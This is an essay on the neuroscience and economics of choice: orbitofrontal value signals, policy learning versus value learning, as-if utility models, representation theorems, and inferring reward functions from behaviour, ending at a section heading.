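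Several findings support this view. The cells responded the same way whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, so they weren't simply preparing an eye movement. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* reports that location again made little difference in recordings from 786 neurons in two monkeys, whose options also differed in the cost of the action needed to choose them. Some of these neurons, however, followed the value of the high-cost or low-cost option instead of the value of a particular juice.

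The cells' responses to a juice also seem not to depend on which other juice is offered. In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) gave monkeys a mix of choices between juices A and B, B and C, and A and C. Cells for juice B responded to it in the same way whether the alternative was A or C. Values that stay fixed across menus would keep a monkey's preferences transitive.

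When a monkey sometimes chooses juice A and sometimes juice B from the same offer, small fluctuations in the activity of offer value cells help predict which it will choose. The link is weaker than the one between sensory neurons and an animal's judgements about what it sees, but stronger than chance.

### Changing choices with an electric current

All of this evidence is correlational. In 2020 Sébastien Ballesta and others in Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory stimulated the neurons to test whether they affect choices. Neurons for different juices are intermixed, so the researchers couldn't excite only those for one juice. They designed two experiments to get around this.

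In the first experiment, the monkey saw the two offers one after the other. On about half the trials, the researchers passed a current of at least 100 microamps through the orbitofrontal cortex during one of the offers. Over 29 sessions, a current during the first offer shifted choices towards the second. Over another 25, a current during the second offer shifted choices towards the first and made them more variable. The relative value of the juices didn't change in either case.

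In the second experiment, the current was weaker, at 50 microamps, and the monkey saw both offers at once. Offer value cells adjust to the range of values in a session. If offers of A range from 0 to 10 units and offers of B from 0 to 4, the cells for A and the cells for B both use their full range of firing rates, so an extra spike represents more value in a cell for A than in a cell for B. Suppose the current raises the firing of both sets of cells by a tenth of that range. This is like adding 1 unit to A but only 0.4 to B, so the monkey should choose A more often.

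The choices shifted as predicted. Across sessions, the correlation between the difference in ranges and the shift in choices was 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other, so the difference accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation in the first monkey's shifts and 8 per cent in the second's. The monkeys also responded faster under stimulation, as they normally do when the juice they choose is worth more.

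A referee in the study's published *Peer Review File* suggested another explanation. The juice with the wider range might also be the one the monkey usually took, and a monkey confused by the current might choose it out of habit. Range and usual choice were correlated. But in 31 sessions where the monkeys had split their choices almost evenly, the shift still correlated with the difference in ranges, at 0.45 or higher.

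Another referee doubted that the orbitofrontal cortex compares the offers, and suggested that a strong current might have disrupted fibres passing through to other regions. Also, to compare the offers there, the monkey would have to hold the first offer's value in the region while viewing the second. A current applied then should affect both values and so weaken the bias, but the bias was as strong as before. The researchers replied that cells for the first offer don't keep firing during the delay, and speculated that another region, or the connections between neurons, might store its value.

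Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, addressed the worry about passing fibres by using much weaker currents, of 5 to 15 microamps. Stimulation during the second offer (42 sessions) made choices more variable without changing the juices' relative value, while stimulation during the first offer (49 sessions) didn't make them more variable. The monkeys made no more errors, responded as quickly as before and were no more likely to repeat their last choice. Since a comparison can begin only when the second offer appears, Ballesta and colleagues concluded that the current had disrupted the comparison and left the values intact.

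These experiments are good evidence that the region influences choices between juices, but they don't show that the cells carry the value of a whole juice option. Padoa-Schioppa goes much further than this evidence, telling WashU Medicine that the same circuit probably handles choices of career and spouse.

### Amounts, differences and single attributes

In these experiments, an offer's value is the number of drops multiplied by a constant for that juice. Within a session, a cell whose activity follows the value of juice A therefore can't be distinguished from one whose activity follows the amount of juice A. A chooser who compares attributes would also need cells that follow amounts. The stimulation experiment with different ranges has the same ambiguity, because cells that adjusted to the range of amounts would produce the same shift.

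Chosen value cells are better evidence of a common scale, because they have to fire equally for one drop of A and three of B. But they track the value of whichever juice the monkey takes, so they may reflect a choice the monkey has already made. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues came closer to testing whole options in 2019 by offering monkeys bundles of two juices. Some orbitofrontal neurons followed the value of the whole bundle, and others followed only one of its juices.

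A signal for the difference between two values is even weaker evidence. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) showed monkeys two pictures in turn, each standing for a certain value. When the second picture appeared, many neurons encoded the difference between the two values. But Tversky's two models produce the same difference when the difference functions are linear, so these neurons are consistent with both.

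A neuron that tracks one attribute at a time can appear to track value. In *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models*, Piantadosi and Hayden simulated many pairs of gambles, drawing each chance of winning and each prize at random between 0 and 1. For each pair, they calculated the signal a brain would need at the last step of their rule, which is the difference between the gambles on whichever attribute has the larger relative difference. This signal had a correlation of 0.83 with the difference in expected value. It also had a correlation of 0.45 with the first gamble's chance of winning, so a researcher might mistake it for a signal about one gamble alone.

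Brain scans add to the problem because they average over many neurons. If some neurons in a small patch of brain track the chance of winning and others track the size of the prize, the patch's average activity will track the value of the gamble even though no single neuron does.

A correlation of 0.83 leaves about 31 per cent of the variation unexplained, so well-chosen gambles could separate the two signals. Suppose gamble 1 gives a 0.8 chance of a prize of 0.5, and gamble 2 a 0.4 chance of 0.6. The chances have the larger relative difference, so the rule's signal is 0.4, while the difference in expected value is 0.16. If the prizes rise to 0.9 and 0.95, the rule's signal stays at 0.4 but the difference in expected value rises to 0.34. A neuron that fires more with the larger prizes isn't following the rule's signal.

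Piantadosi and Hayden suggest two other signs that the brain uses their rule. Brain activity might differ in kind depending on which attribute decides the choice, and picking an attribute should take the most effort when the options differ by similar relative amounts on each attribute. The rule also gives no reason to expect a neuron that responds to a gamble as a whole in the same way whatever the alternative is.

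### Measuring value without using choices

Hayden and Niv (2021) make a broader criticism in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. They use "value" to mean a single number for an item, on a scale that covers every kind of good and on which the differences between numbers are meaningful. They accept that the brain can compute such numbers when it needs to, but doubt that it normally makes choices by computing them.

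Their first objection is that researchers can measure an animal's values only through its choices, so anything that influences choice will be correlated with measured value. A valuable option attracts attention, raises arousal and makes the animal act more vigorously, and each of these affects neurons in the regions that researchers associate with value. A cell might also respond to the identity of a juice rather than its value. If the order of its responses to three juices, from weakest to strongest, were random, they would consistently rise or consistently fall with value one time in three.

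Hayden and Niv illustrate the danger with bees. A swarm looking for a new home sends out scouts, and possible sites differ in about 20 ways that matter. Each scout checks only three or four of these, and badly. When it returns, it signals how good the site seemed, and sites that attract supporters attract still more. A scientist who recorded the signals would find that they correlated with each site's value, although no bee had calculated that value.

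Some of these objections apply more strongly to other experiments than to the juice studies. A random response to identity wouldn't make a cell's firing rise steadily with the number of drops, and a plan to look left wouldn't explain cells whose firing doesn't depend on location. Attention is harder to rule out, even with stimulation, because people and animals tend to choose what they attend to, so exciting cells that direct attention could also change choices.

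Hayden and Niv also dispute how stable the signals are. In 1999 Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found orbitofrontal neurons that responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think most findings resemble this one, and treat the cells whose firing didn't depend on the alternatives as an exception. Defenders of value signals reply that neurons have a limited range of firing rates and adjust it to the values on offer. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range of values doesn't change monkeys' preferences, so some later step must correct for the adjustment. This is plausible, but it means nobody can infer a juice's value from a firing rate without also knowing the range of values on offer.

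The last part of the objection is more philosophical. Even if we found neurons whose activity tracked an animal's preferences perfectly, they might encode preference rather than value. The two may differ, since training that only directs attention to an item can make people choose it more often, apparently without making it worth more. To show that the neurons encode value, we would need a case like this in which their activity tracked value instead of preference. But we can't identify such a case if we measure value only by preference. Hayden and Niv call this "the neuroeconomic relativity problem".

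### Learning what to do or learning what things are worth

Hayden and Niv propose that animals often learn which option to take without learning what each option is worth. Both kinds of learning can be modeled with simple equations. Suppose a monkey repeatedly chooses between two pictures, x and y, and on one trial takes x and receives r drops of juice.

| | Value learning | Direct policy learning |
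|---|---|---|
| What the monkey stores | Q, an estimate of each picture's payoff | H, a tendency to choose each picture, and V, the average payoff from this pair |
| Change for x, the chosen picture | Q(x) ← Q(x) + α[r − Q(x)] | H(x) ← H(x) + b[r − V][1 − P(x)] |
| Change for y, the rejected picture | none | H(y) ← H(y) − b[r − V]P(y) |
| Change in the average | none stored | V ← V + α[r − V] |
| Chance of choosing x next time | 1/(1 + e^(−[Q(x) − Q(y)]/s)) | 1/(1 + e^(−[H(x) − H(y)])) |

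The arrow means "becomes", P is the chance of choosing a picture, α and b set the speed of learning, and s is the noise in the choices. This version of policy learning is an "actor-critic" method, in which the critic learns V and the actor uses V to determine whether the last choice turned out better or worse than usual.

Suppose a circle always gives 3 drops and a square always gives 2. In value learning, Q approaches 3 for the circle and 2 for the square. In policy learning, suppose V is 2.5, b is 1 and the monkey starts with no preference. Choosing the circle gives 0.5 drops more than V, which raises H for the circle by 0.25 and lowers H for the square by the same amount. Choosing the square gives 0.5 drops less than V, which changes both H values in the same way. The monkey learns to choose the circle under both kinds of learning.

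With more training, the gap between the two tendencies keeps growing, but more and more slowly. When it reaches 4, the monkey takes the circle 98 per cent of the time. A value learner with s at 0.25 also takes it 98 per cent of the time, because the difference of 1 drop divided by 0.25 is 4. The monkey's choices after this training therefore don't show which kind of learner it is.

Now suppose the monkey has separately learned to choose between a star, which pays 1 drop, and a cross, which pays nothing. With the same amount of training on each pair, the stored numbers are:

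| Picture | Drops | Value learner's Q | Policy learner's H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Square | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Star | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cross | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The learners choose differently when the square is newly paired with the star. The value learner takes the square 98 per cent of the time, because the square gives 2 drops and the star gives 1. The policy learner takes the star 98 per cent of the time, because it has learned to choose the star and avoid the square.

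Stefano Palminteri and colleagues ran a test like this on people in 2015. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward, and separately which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. After each choice they saw what both options would have given. When they later chose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones, they tended to take the punishing one, whereas someone who had learned what each option was worth would have taken the rewarding one.

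Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw had reported related evidence in 2011. Participants again saw the results of both options, and their choices and brain activity suggested that they were adjusting the two in opposite directions. Policy learning predicts this, because raising the tendency to choose one option lowers the tendency to choose the other. A value learner would instead update each option from its own result.

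These findings are evidence against fixed values, but values that depend on context could explain Palminteri's result too. If people store how much better or worse each option is than the average of its pair, the square gets −0.5 and the star gets 0.5, so they will choose the star. Palminteri and colleagues described the effect as a contextual modulation of value signals.

A policy learner also needs some kind of scale for rewards. To judge whether a sip of apple juice was better than usual after a run of orange juice, the monkey has to compare the two. Hayden and Niv accept that such models assume a common scale, though not necessarily one with all the properties economists want. So policy learning removes the utility stage from the choice itself, but the monkey still compares apple with orange when it drinks.

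Another test is to let an animal eat its fill of one food, which makes that food worth less to it, and see whether it immediately switches to a picture that leads to a different food. A policy learner won't, because its tendencies change only when it chooses and experiences the result. A value learner that relies on a stored Q won't either. To switch at once, an animal must know which food each picture leads to and how much it wants that food now. This test can therefore show that an animal is using current values, but failing it doesn't show that the animal is a policy learner.

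Recent work suggests that policy learning and neural values may be compatible. Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, trained 20 simulated neural networks on choices between goods that varied in amount and probability. They used a method that improves a policy directly, with a critic to predict future reward. All 20 networks developed units for offer value, chosen value and choice, much like the cells in monkeys. The networks also generalised to offers they hadn't met in training, which they couldn't have done by storing a separate tendency for each familiar picture.

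Battista and colleagues then cut the connections among the units that receive the inputs. The networks could no longer choose, but they still contained information about the value of each offer. In these networks, valuing the offers and comparing them are separate steps, and the connections from the inputs store how much one good is worth relative to another.

This weakens the inference from how an animal learns to what its brain represents. But it isn't evidence that monkeys have the same circuit. The researchers rewarded the networks according to values they had set in advance, and training the critic to predict those rewards probably made the networks more likely to represent value.

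### Switching the region off

If the orbitofrontal cortex supplies the values that choices depend on, switching it off should disrupt those choices. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2018) tested this in six rats. The rats touched one of two screens to choose between different numbers of food pellets in flavours such as bacon, banana and chocolate. Their preferences were often strong, and some rats treated one pellet of a flavour as worth several of another.

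The researchers had given neurons in the medial part of the region a protein that makes them less active under green light. On half the trials in a session, they shone the light from the start of the trial until the rat chose. If these neurons signal how much the rat values one flavour relative to the other, then suppressing them should make the rat care only about the number of pellets, and its indifference point should move towards a one-to-one ratio of pellets.

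Over 50 sessions, turning on the light changed the average indifference point, about 1.65 pellets to one, by only 0.3 per cent. The experiment could have detected a shift of about a tenth. Choices didn't become more variable either, and the relative values of different pairs of flavours were about as consistent with one another with the light on as with it off.

The light did reduce the neurons' firing in brain slices from three of the rats. It also made the other rats give up sooner when each new pellet took more lever presses than the last.

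Gardner and colleagues had already found that switching off the lateral orbitofrontal cortex left the same kind of choice intact, though it did stop rats from adjusting when a food lost its value. They suggest that several circuits can each support familiar choices, and that the orbitofrontal cortex matters more when choices are new or changing.

The result was different in mice. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that switching off the lateral orbital area badly disrupted choices between juices. According to Ballesta and colleagues, the mice fell back on habits such as licking on the same side or repeating their last choice. The difference could come from the species, the amount of training or how completely each method silenced the neurons, but nobody has yet settled which.

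The rat results are strong evidence against the idea that every value must pass through a single place in the orbitofrontal cortex. They are weaker evidence against a utility stage, because the rats could have computed the value of each offer elsewhere, or in several places at once. The mouse results show that the area is needed for the mice's task, but they don't show what it computes.

Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, describes a second theory of the orbitofrontal cortex, which has gained ground since the early 2010s. On this theory, the region represents the state of the task an animal is in, such as which rule currently applies, and value is only one part of that state. Barack finds lesion evidence against both theories. Monkeys with damage to the region can still learn which objects bring rewards, which is hard to explain if the region stores values. In another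 task, monkeys with extensive damage could still keep track of an unseen strategy, which is also a problem for the task-state theory. Padoa-Schioppa answers the first problem by distinguishing the values animals use in choosing from those they use in learning. Barack calls the debate "lively and ongoing".

### What would count as a utility stage

A convincing demonstration of a utility signal would need options with several attributes, such as drinks that differ in flavour, amount and the chance of getting them. Before the monkey chooses, the same group of neurons would have to respond equally to any drinks the monkey finds equally good, however different their attributes. This should hold for new combinations of attributes and whatever the alternative is. Neurons that encode a single attribute would fail this test, as would neurons that encode only the difference between two drinks.

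Hayden and Niv propose a version of this test that uses addition. If two pictures each signal 0.1 ml of juice, a new combination of both should produce the same response as a single picture that signals 0.2 ml. They knew of no experiment that had tried it. The test would help rule out neurons that merely recognise familiar pictures. But neurons that add up amounts of juice would also pass, so the test would have to include different flavours and probabilities.

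Matching responses could still be a by-product of attention, so the researchers would also have to alter the responses and see whether the monkey's choices change. Raising the signal for one drink alone should make the monkey act as though that drink had improved by a fixed number of drops, whatever the alternative. If choices shifted in this way, and the researchers could show that the monkey wasn't simply paying more attention to the drink, the neurons would be supplying a total that the monkey uses to choose. Ballesta and colleagues' experiments come closest to this test, but their electrical current excited the cells for both juices, and the options were too simple to distinguish a total from an amount.

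Hayden and Niv would also require the signal to stay the same when training changes an animal's preferences without changing what the items are worth. That is a reasonable test of whether neurons measure worth, but the wrong test for a utility stage, because a number that determines choices has to change when the choices do.

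## The economist's reading: utility as a summary of choices

Bernheim (2008) explains in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics* that economists usually assume only that people act as if they maximise utility, not that the brain gives each option a value and picks the highest. Many economists will therefore keep using utility functions even if nobody ever finds a utility signal in the brain. On this view, it isn't a problem that a checklist or a comparison of attributes can produce the same choices as maximising utility, because economists only ever meant the utility function to summarise those choices.

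### The billiard player

Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage defended expected utility theory in this way in 1948. They compared the chooser to an expert billiard player, who plays as if they had measured every angle and solved the equations for the paths of the balls. Anyone who assumes that the player does this will predict the shots well, even if the player knows no mathematics. Friedman and Savage wrote that people similarly behave as if they calculated and compared expected utilities. It doesn't count against the theory if people say they don't do this. Economists call a model used this way an as-if model.

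Friedman argued in 1953 that an expert billiards player must reach roughly the right answer somehow, or they wouldn't be an expert. That is a good reason to trust a model that treats the player as solving equations, as long as the table is an ordinary one. But suppose the club fits new cushions that return the ball more slowly, and tells its players by how much. Even if two players' shots were indistinguishable on the old table, one who really solved equations could use the new figure and play as well as ever, while one who played by feel would miss shots for a week or two.

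### Why economics might need only choices

In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) argue that all of economics should adopt the as-if attitude. In their view, an economic theory has no content beyond the choices it predicts, so if two theories predict the same choices, economists should treat them as one. The additive model and Tversky's difference model with linear functions would then be a single theory written in two ways.

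In a passage that the economics blog Noahpinion (2015) quotes, they also argue that economists don't need evidence other than choices. If psychology or neuroscience inspires a new theory that predicts different choices from the old one, economists can test it on choices. If it predicts the same choices, it makes no difference to economics. They say a doctor can't find out how much someone dislikes risk by examining them, because only the person's choices reveal it.

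Bernheim is more hopeful about brain research but shares part of this worry. He imagines a graduate student who can predict which shoppers will buy milk by watching who reaches for a carton. The predictions are excellent, but they don't help an economist predict the effect of a milk tax. Brain activity during a choice may be no more useful for that purpose than watching shoppers reach.

Bernheim also points out that the textbook model of choice doesn't depend on a utility stage. A brain could always take the option that excites certain neurons most and still choose in cycles, if the excitement depended on the menu. Someone who uses a checklist chooses consistently without any such signal. So finding out whether the brain has a utility stage wouldn't settle whether people choose as the textbook predicts.

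### Preferences as states of mind

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call Gul and Pesendorfer's position behaviourism, after the school of psychology that tried to do without mental states. They defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real states that explain what people choose. Even if choices are economists' only evidence, their theories can be about more than choices. Archaeologists, for example, have only pots and other remains as evidence, but their theories are about the people who used them. Dietrich and List also see no reason to limit the evidence to choices forever, since other sciences keep finding ways to observe what was once unobservable.

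The economist Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who is offered a large, a medium and a small apple and takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices. Sen's explanation is that the guest likes big apples but is too polite to take the biggest. Another guest might make the same choices because they believe the biggest apple in any bowl tastes the worst. The two guests would choose differently if they were alone in the kitchen, because the polite guest would take the large apple and the suspicious guest would still avoid it.

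Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that taking an apple in the kitchen is also a choice, so choices are enough. That is true if someone can arrange the test. But an economist who has seen the guests choose only at dinner parties has to predict what they will do in the kitchen, and asking them why they chose as they did would help.

Dietrich and List's main argument for mentalism is that scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories require, as physicists do with electrons. The best theories in economics require preferences or something like them, so economists should accept that preferences exist unless they doubt those theories.

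This argument works well when there is one best theory. But when a utility model and a checklist fit the same choices, it supports believing in a utility for each option if we start from one model and in a list of aspects if we start from the other. In such cases, Dietrich and List advise looking for wider evidence and, if that fails, preferring the theory that explains the observations most economically. That is sensible, but it leaves the utility stage an open question.

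They also define a preference partly by its role in motivating a person's actions. By that standard, a tenant who goes through a checklist has preferences just as much as one who adds up points. Clarke, in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, objects that if we define mental states by their roles, claims about them amount to claims about how people respond to what they encounter. If Clarke is right, there is no sharp line between mentalism and behaviourism, and whether knowing how someone chooses improves a particular prediction matters more than whether we call preferences real.

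### Heuristics as as-if models

Many behavioural economists reject as-if reasoning and present prospect theory as an account of what goes on in people's minds. Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer replied in 2010 that behavioural economics relies on as-if arguments as much as the economics it criticises. Someone who literally followed prospect theory would have to distort a known probability, multiply the result by a subjective value, and repeat this for every gamble. Berg and Gigerenzer argue that a realistic theory has to describe steps people could take, as simple heuristics do.

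But some heuristics aren't so simple. The inventors of the priority heuristic reserve it for difficult choices, and they later said that people don't use it when one gamble's expected value is at least twice the other's. To check whether it is, a chooser would apparently have to work out both expected values.

The heuristic that *Money Earlier or Later?* proposed for choices over time is at least as demanding as working out two discounted values. For a choice between £60 in 60 days and £80 in 90 days, the chooser finds the difference in money (£20), the relative difference in money (0.29), the difference in delay (30 days) and the relative difference in delay (0.4), then multiplies each by its own weight and adds up the results.

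One response is to treat every current model of choice as an as-if model and judge it by how simply and accurately it predicts. The main reasons given for this are weak ones, namely that the calculations look too hard for most people and that nobody notices doing them. People don't notice their brains combining the images from their two eyes to judge distance either, but experiments show that this happens. Experiments could also test whether people total up options without noticing. Pachur and colleagues tested the priority heuristic as a description of a process by recording which boxes people opened, so the heuristic could have passed or failed regardless of what people chose.

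### Beliefs on a different scale

Philosophers have found a similar equivalence for beliefs. A representation theorem shows that if someone's preferences meet certain axioms, we can describe them as having utilities and degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, and as choosing whatever has the highest expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that philosophers use these theorems both to say what degrees of belief and utilities are, and to justify the rules that degrees of belief should be probabilities and that people should maximise expected utility.

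Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that the same preferences also fit beliefs that break the laws of probability. Take a person's probability p for each event and replace it with

b = 9p + 1.

An impossible event now gets 1 and a certain one gets 10. If the person's probability of rain is 0.6, b is 6.4 for rain and 4.6 for dry weather. These add up to 11, but they should add up to 10, because one or the other is certain to happen. So b isn't a probability, even if we divide it by 10.

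To keep the person's choices the same, Zynda also changed the rule for combining beliefs with utilities. In the new rule, the person multiplies the utility of each possible result by b − 1 and adds up the products. Since b − 1 = 9p,

Σ (b − 1)u = 9 Σ pu.

Every option gets nine times its expected utility, so the ranking stays the same. The table shows this for two bets, counting each pound as one unit of utility.

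| Beliefs and rule | £10 if it rains | £14 if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities with expected utility | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.4 × 14 = 5.6 |
| Zynda's scale with Zynda's rule | 5.4 × 10 = 54 | 3.6 × 14 = 50.4 |
| Zynda's scale with expected utility | 6.4 × 10 = 64 | 4.6 × 14 = 64.4 |

The last row leads to the other bet, so the new scale works only with the new rule.

Philosophers often argue that people should have probabilistic beliefs because otherwise a bookmaker could sell them a set of bets that is bound to lose. This argument doesn't rule out the beliefs and decision rule Zynda describes, because a person with them accepts exactly the same bets as an ordinary maximiser of expected utility. Zynda concludes that being describable as having probabilities isn't the same as having them. We need a further reason, such as the greater simplicity of the usual description, to infer that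 a person who can be described this way does have probabilities.

We could avoid the problem by defining degrees of belief as the numbers in the standard representation. Meacham and Weisberg think that definitions like this are either inaccurate or uninteresting. Most people's preferences violate the axioms, as do the majority choices that Kahneman and Tversky collected, so the theorem provides no numbers for them. For people whose preferences satisfy the axioms, the definition guarantees that their beliefs are probabilities, but then the rule that beliefs should be probabilities is no longer about confidence in the ordinary sense.

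A realist, who thinks that degrees of belief are real features of people's minds, can answer that Zynda has only changed the notation. On both scales, the person's confidence in rain is 1.5 times their confidence in dry weather, measured from the level for an impossible event (0.6/0.4 = 5.4/3.6). A realist can treat that ratio as real and the number 0.6 as a convention, like a temperature in Celsius. In *Realism and representations in decision theory*, Elliott argues that realists need an account of when two representations are ways of saying the same thing, and proposes one.

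A checklist and a utility function predict the same preferences but describe different steps, so matching predictions can't be enough to make two descriptions the same. Zynda's change of scale looks like mere notation because every number in one description converts directly into a number in the other. The difference between Tversky's two models is harder to dismiss as notation, because only one of them gives each option a total.

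### Redesigning a website

As-if models are most likely to fail when the conditions of choice change. Suppose a letting website shows a table of the monthly rent and travel costs of two flats that are otherwise alike. Ann adds up the costs and takes the flat with the lower total. Ben finds the row with the biggest difference and takes the flat that is cheaper on that row.

| Monthly cost | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Cheaper flat |
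|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | £900 | £980 | Flat 1 by £80 |
| Travel | £150 | £50 | Flat 2 by £100 |

Ann and Ben both take flat 2. With only two rows, Ben's method always leads to the same choice as Ann's, except when there are ties, much as the rule for gambles matches expected value. An economist could fit the same utility function, the negative of total cost, to both of them.

Now the website splits travel into train fares and bus fares. With flat 2, train fares are £60 lower and bus fares are £40 lower. Ann still takes flat 2. Ben now sees the £80 in rent as the biggest difference, so he switches to flat 1. Nothing about the flats has changed, so the economist's utility function predicts that nobody will switch.

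Gul and Pesendorfer can fairly say that Ann and Ben now make different choices, so choice data are enough to tell them apart. But the website's owners want a forecast before they redesign the page, and those choices don't exist until afterward. If the owners ask customers how they decide, or record which figures customers compare, they could learn in advance that some people will behave like Ben.

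Knowing the process helps only if the process stays the same. Bernheim compares the brain to a computer whose choices we have seen on a few kinds of problem. We could predict its choices on any problem if we had the whole program, but if we had only the parts that ran on the problems we have seen, we couldn't be sure it would use them on new ones. Ben, for example, might start adding up the costs once he sees three rows. Bernheim adds that models of how people reason in games have often predicted badly in new games, so a model of the process won't always do better than a model of the choices alone.

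### Which choices are good for the chooser?

Economists also use utility functions to judge whether a policy makes people better off. Ben's choices create a problem, because he takes flat 2 on the old page and flat 1 on the new one. Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a criterion that doesn't need a utility function. Under their criterion, x is better for a person than y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

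The criterion can rank some options even when choices form a cycle. The tenant who squares each gap takes flat A over B, B over C, and C over A. Suppose this tenant takes A when all three are available. The criterion then ranks A above B, because the tenant never takes B when A is available, and ranks B above C for the same reason. It doesn't rank A against C, because the tenant takes C from that pair but A from the full menu.

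The verdicts cannot form a cycle. If A were better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, the tenant could not take any of them when all three were available, but they have to take something.

The criterion doesn't rank the two flats for Ben, even though their only difference is that flat 2 costs £20 less. Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices that people made without the relevant information. Bernheim extends this to choices made by people who had the information in front of them but didn't take it in. If Ben never looked at the bus fares, we could discard his choice on the new page and conclude that flat 2 is better for him. This approach therefore needs evidence about attention as well as choices.

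But Ben may have read every figure and still used a poor rule, choosing by the biggest difference. To discard his choice, we would have to say that he cares about total cost and made a mistake, rather than that he cares especially about rent.

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argue that telling mistakes from preferences always takes assumptions that go beyond the choices. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads three times, and someone chooses a bet that pays £10 if the next flip is tails over one that pays £12 if it is heads. They may wrongly believe that tails is due and has a probability of 0.6, which makes the tails bet look worth £6 and the heads bet £4.80. Or they may know that the probability is 0.5 but care 1.5 times as much about a pound they receive after tails as one they receive after heads.

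In both explanations, a pound on tails has 1.5 times the weight of a pound on heads, so they predict the same choice for every bet on this toss. But they have different implications for what is good for the person. The person would be better off with the bet on heads if the belief is wrong, but chose correctly if they care more about money after tails.

Caring about money in that way would be very odd, and if we assume that nobody does, we can conclude that the choice was a mistake. The assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the person's choices, and similar assumptions are less safe in other cases. Someone who pays a high price for flood insurance may overestimate the chance of a flood, or may know the chance and expect to need money badly after one. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour have since proved that this problem arises more generally.

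We could ask people how likely they think a flood is, which is the kind of evidence Dietrich and List want economists to use. Asking people how well off they are is less reliable. Bernheim points out that someone who rates their happiness from 1 to 7 has to decide what each number means, and may use 4 for whatever is normal in their circumstances. If their life improves and they get used to it, they may still answer 4.

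Bernheim would trust a choice over any brain-based measure of well-being if the person chose the same way regardless of how or when the options were presented. This condition is demanding because even the order of the options can change a choice. The satisficing tenant, who sees flat B before flat D, never takes D when B is available, so B is better for them on Bernheim and Rangel's criterion. If they saw D first, they would take it, and the criterion would no longer favour either flat.

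## Inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour

Computer scientists face the same difficulty as economists when they try to make a machine learn what people want by watching them. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a policy specifies which action the agent takes in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the program looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the researcher observes the policy, assumes some relation between the policy and the rewards, and solves for the rewards. A system that inferred a driver's goals could plan a better route, whereas one that only copied the driver would drive no better than the driver and might fail on a new road.

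### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out this problem in 2000, pointed out that even optimal behaviour fits many reward functions. One of them is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal because each receives the same total reward.

Some of this ambiguity, such as the choice of zero point and unit, is harmless. More observations can remove some of the rest. If someone walks home past a bakery every day, they may enjoy the smell or just be taking the shortest route. When roadworks make that route longer, we can see whether they still take it. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that observing optimal behaviour in enough different environments resolves this kind of doubt.

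Researchers also need a rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour. The earliest methods picked the one under which the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin, which rules out a reward of zero everywhere. Since 2008, most methods have instead assumed that people choose with the logistic noise described earlier. Both approaches assume that people mostly do what is best by their own standards and that their mistakes are random.

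### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what we could infer without that assumption. They describe an agent as a pair. The reward function, R, contains what the agent wants. The planner, p, is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains everything about how the agent pursues what it wants, including its biases. The pair is compatible with a policy π if

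p(R) = π.

The observer is assumed to know the whole policy already, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so watching for longer can't help.

Suppose a person always takes cake when offered cake or an apple. At least three planner-reward pairs are compatible with this:

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for apple | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
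| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Cake |
| Fixed: takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Cake |

An assistant who wants to please this person should bring cake if the planner is rational and an apple if it is anti-rational. If the planner is fixed and the rewards are zero, it makes no difference what the assistant brings. This last model is utility-free because the planner produces the choice directly, like the café customer's habit of taking ham, without using the rewards.

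The anti-rational planner is far-fetched, but milder versions of it are familiar. Someone on a diet might give the apple a reward of 1 and the cake 0 but have a planner that picks whatever is sweetest, so they too would always choose the cake.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a no-free-lunch theorem: for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. A planner that ignores its input and always outputs the observed policy is enough to prove this. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

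They combine this with an earlier result by Tom Everitt and others about an assistant's regret, which is the reward it misses by not acting in the best way. If the assistant knows nothing about the reward function, then whatever it does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. With rewards between −1 and 1, the largest regret in the cake example is 2, when the assistant brings an apple to someone whose reward is 1 for cake and −1 for an apple. The assistant can keep its expected regret down to 1 by tossing a coin, but it can't guarantee anything lower.

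### Can we just choose the simplest explanation?

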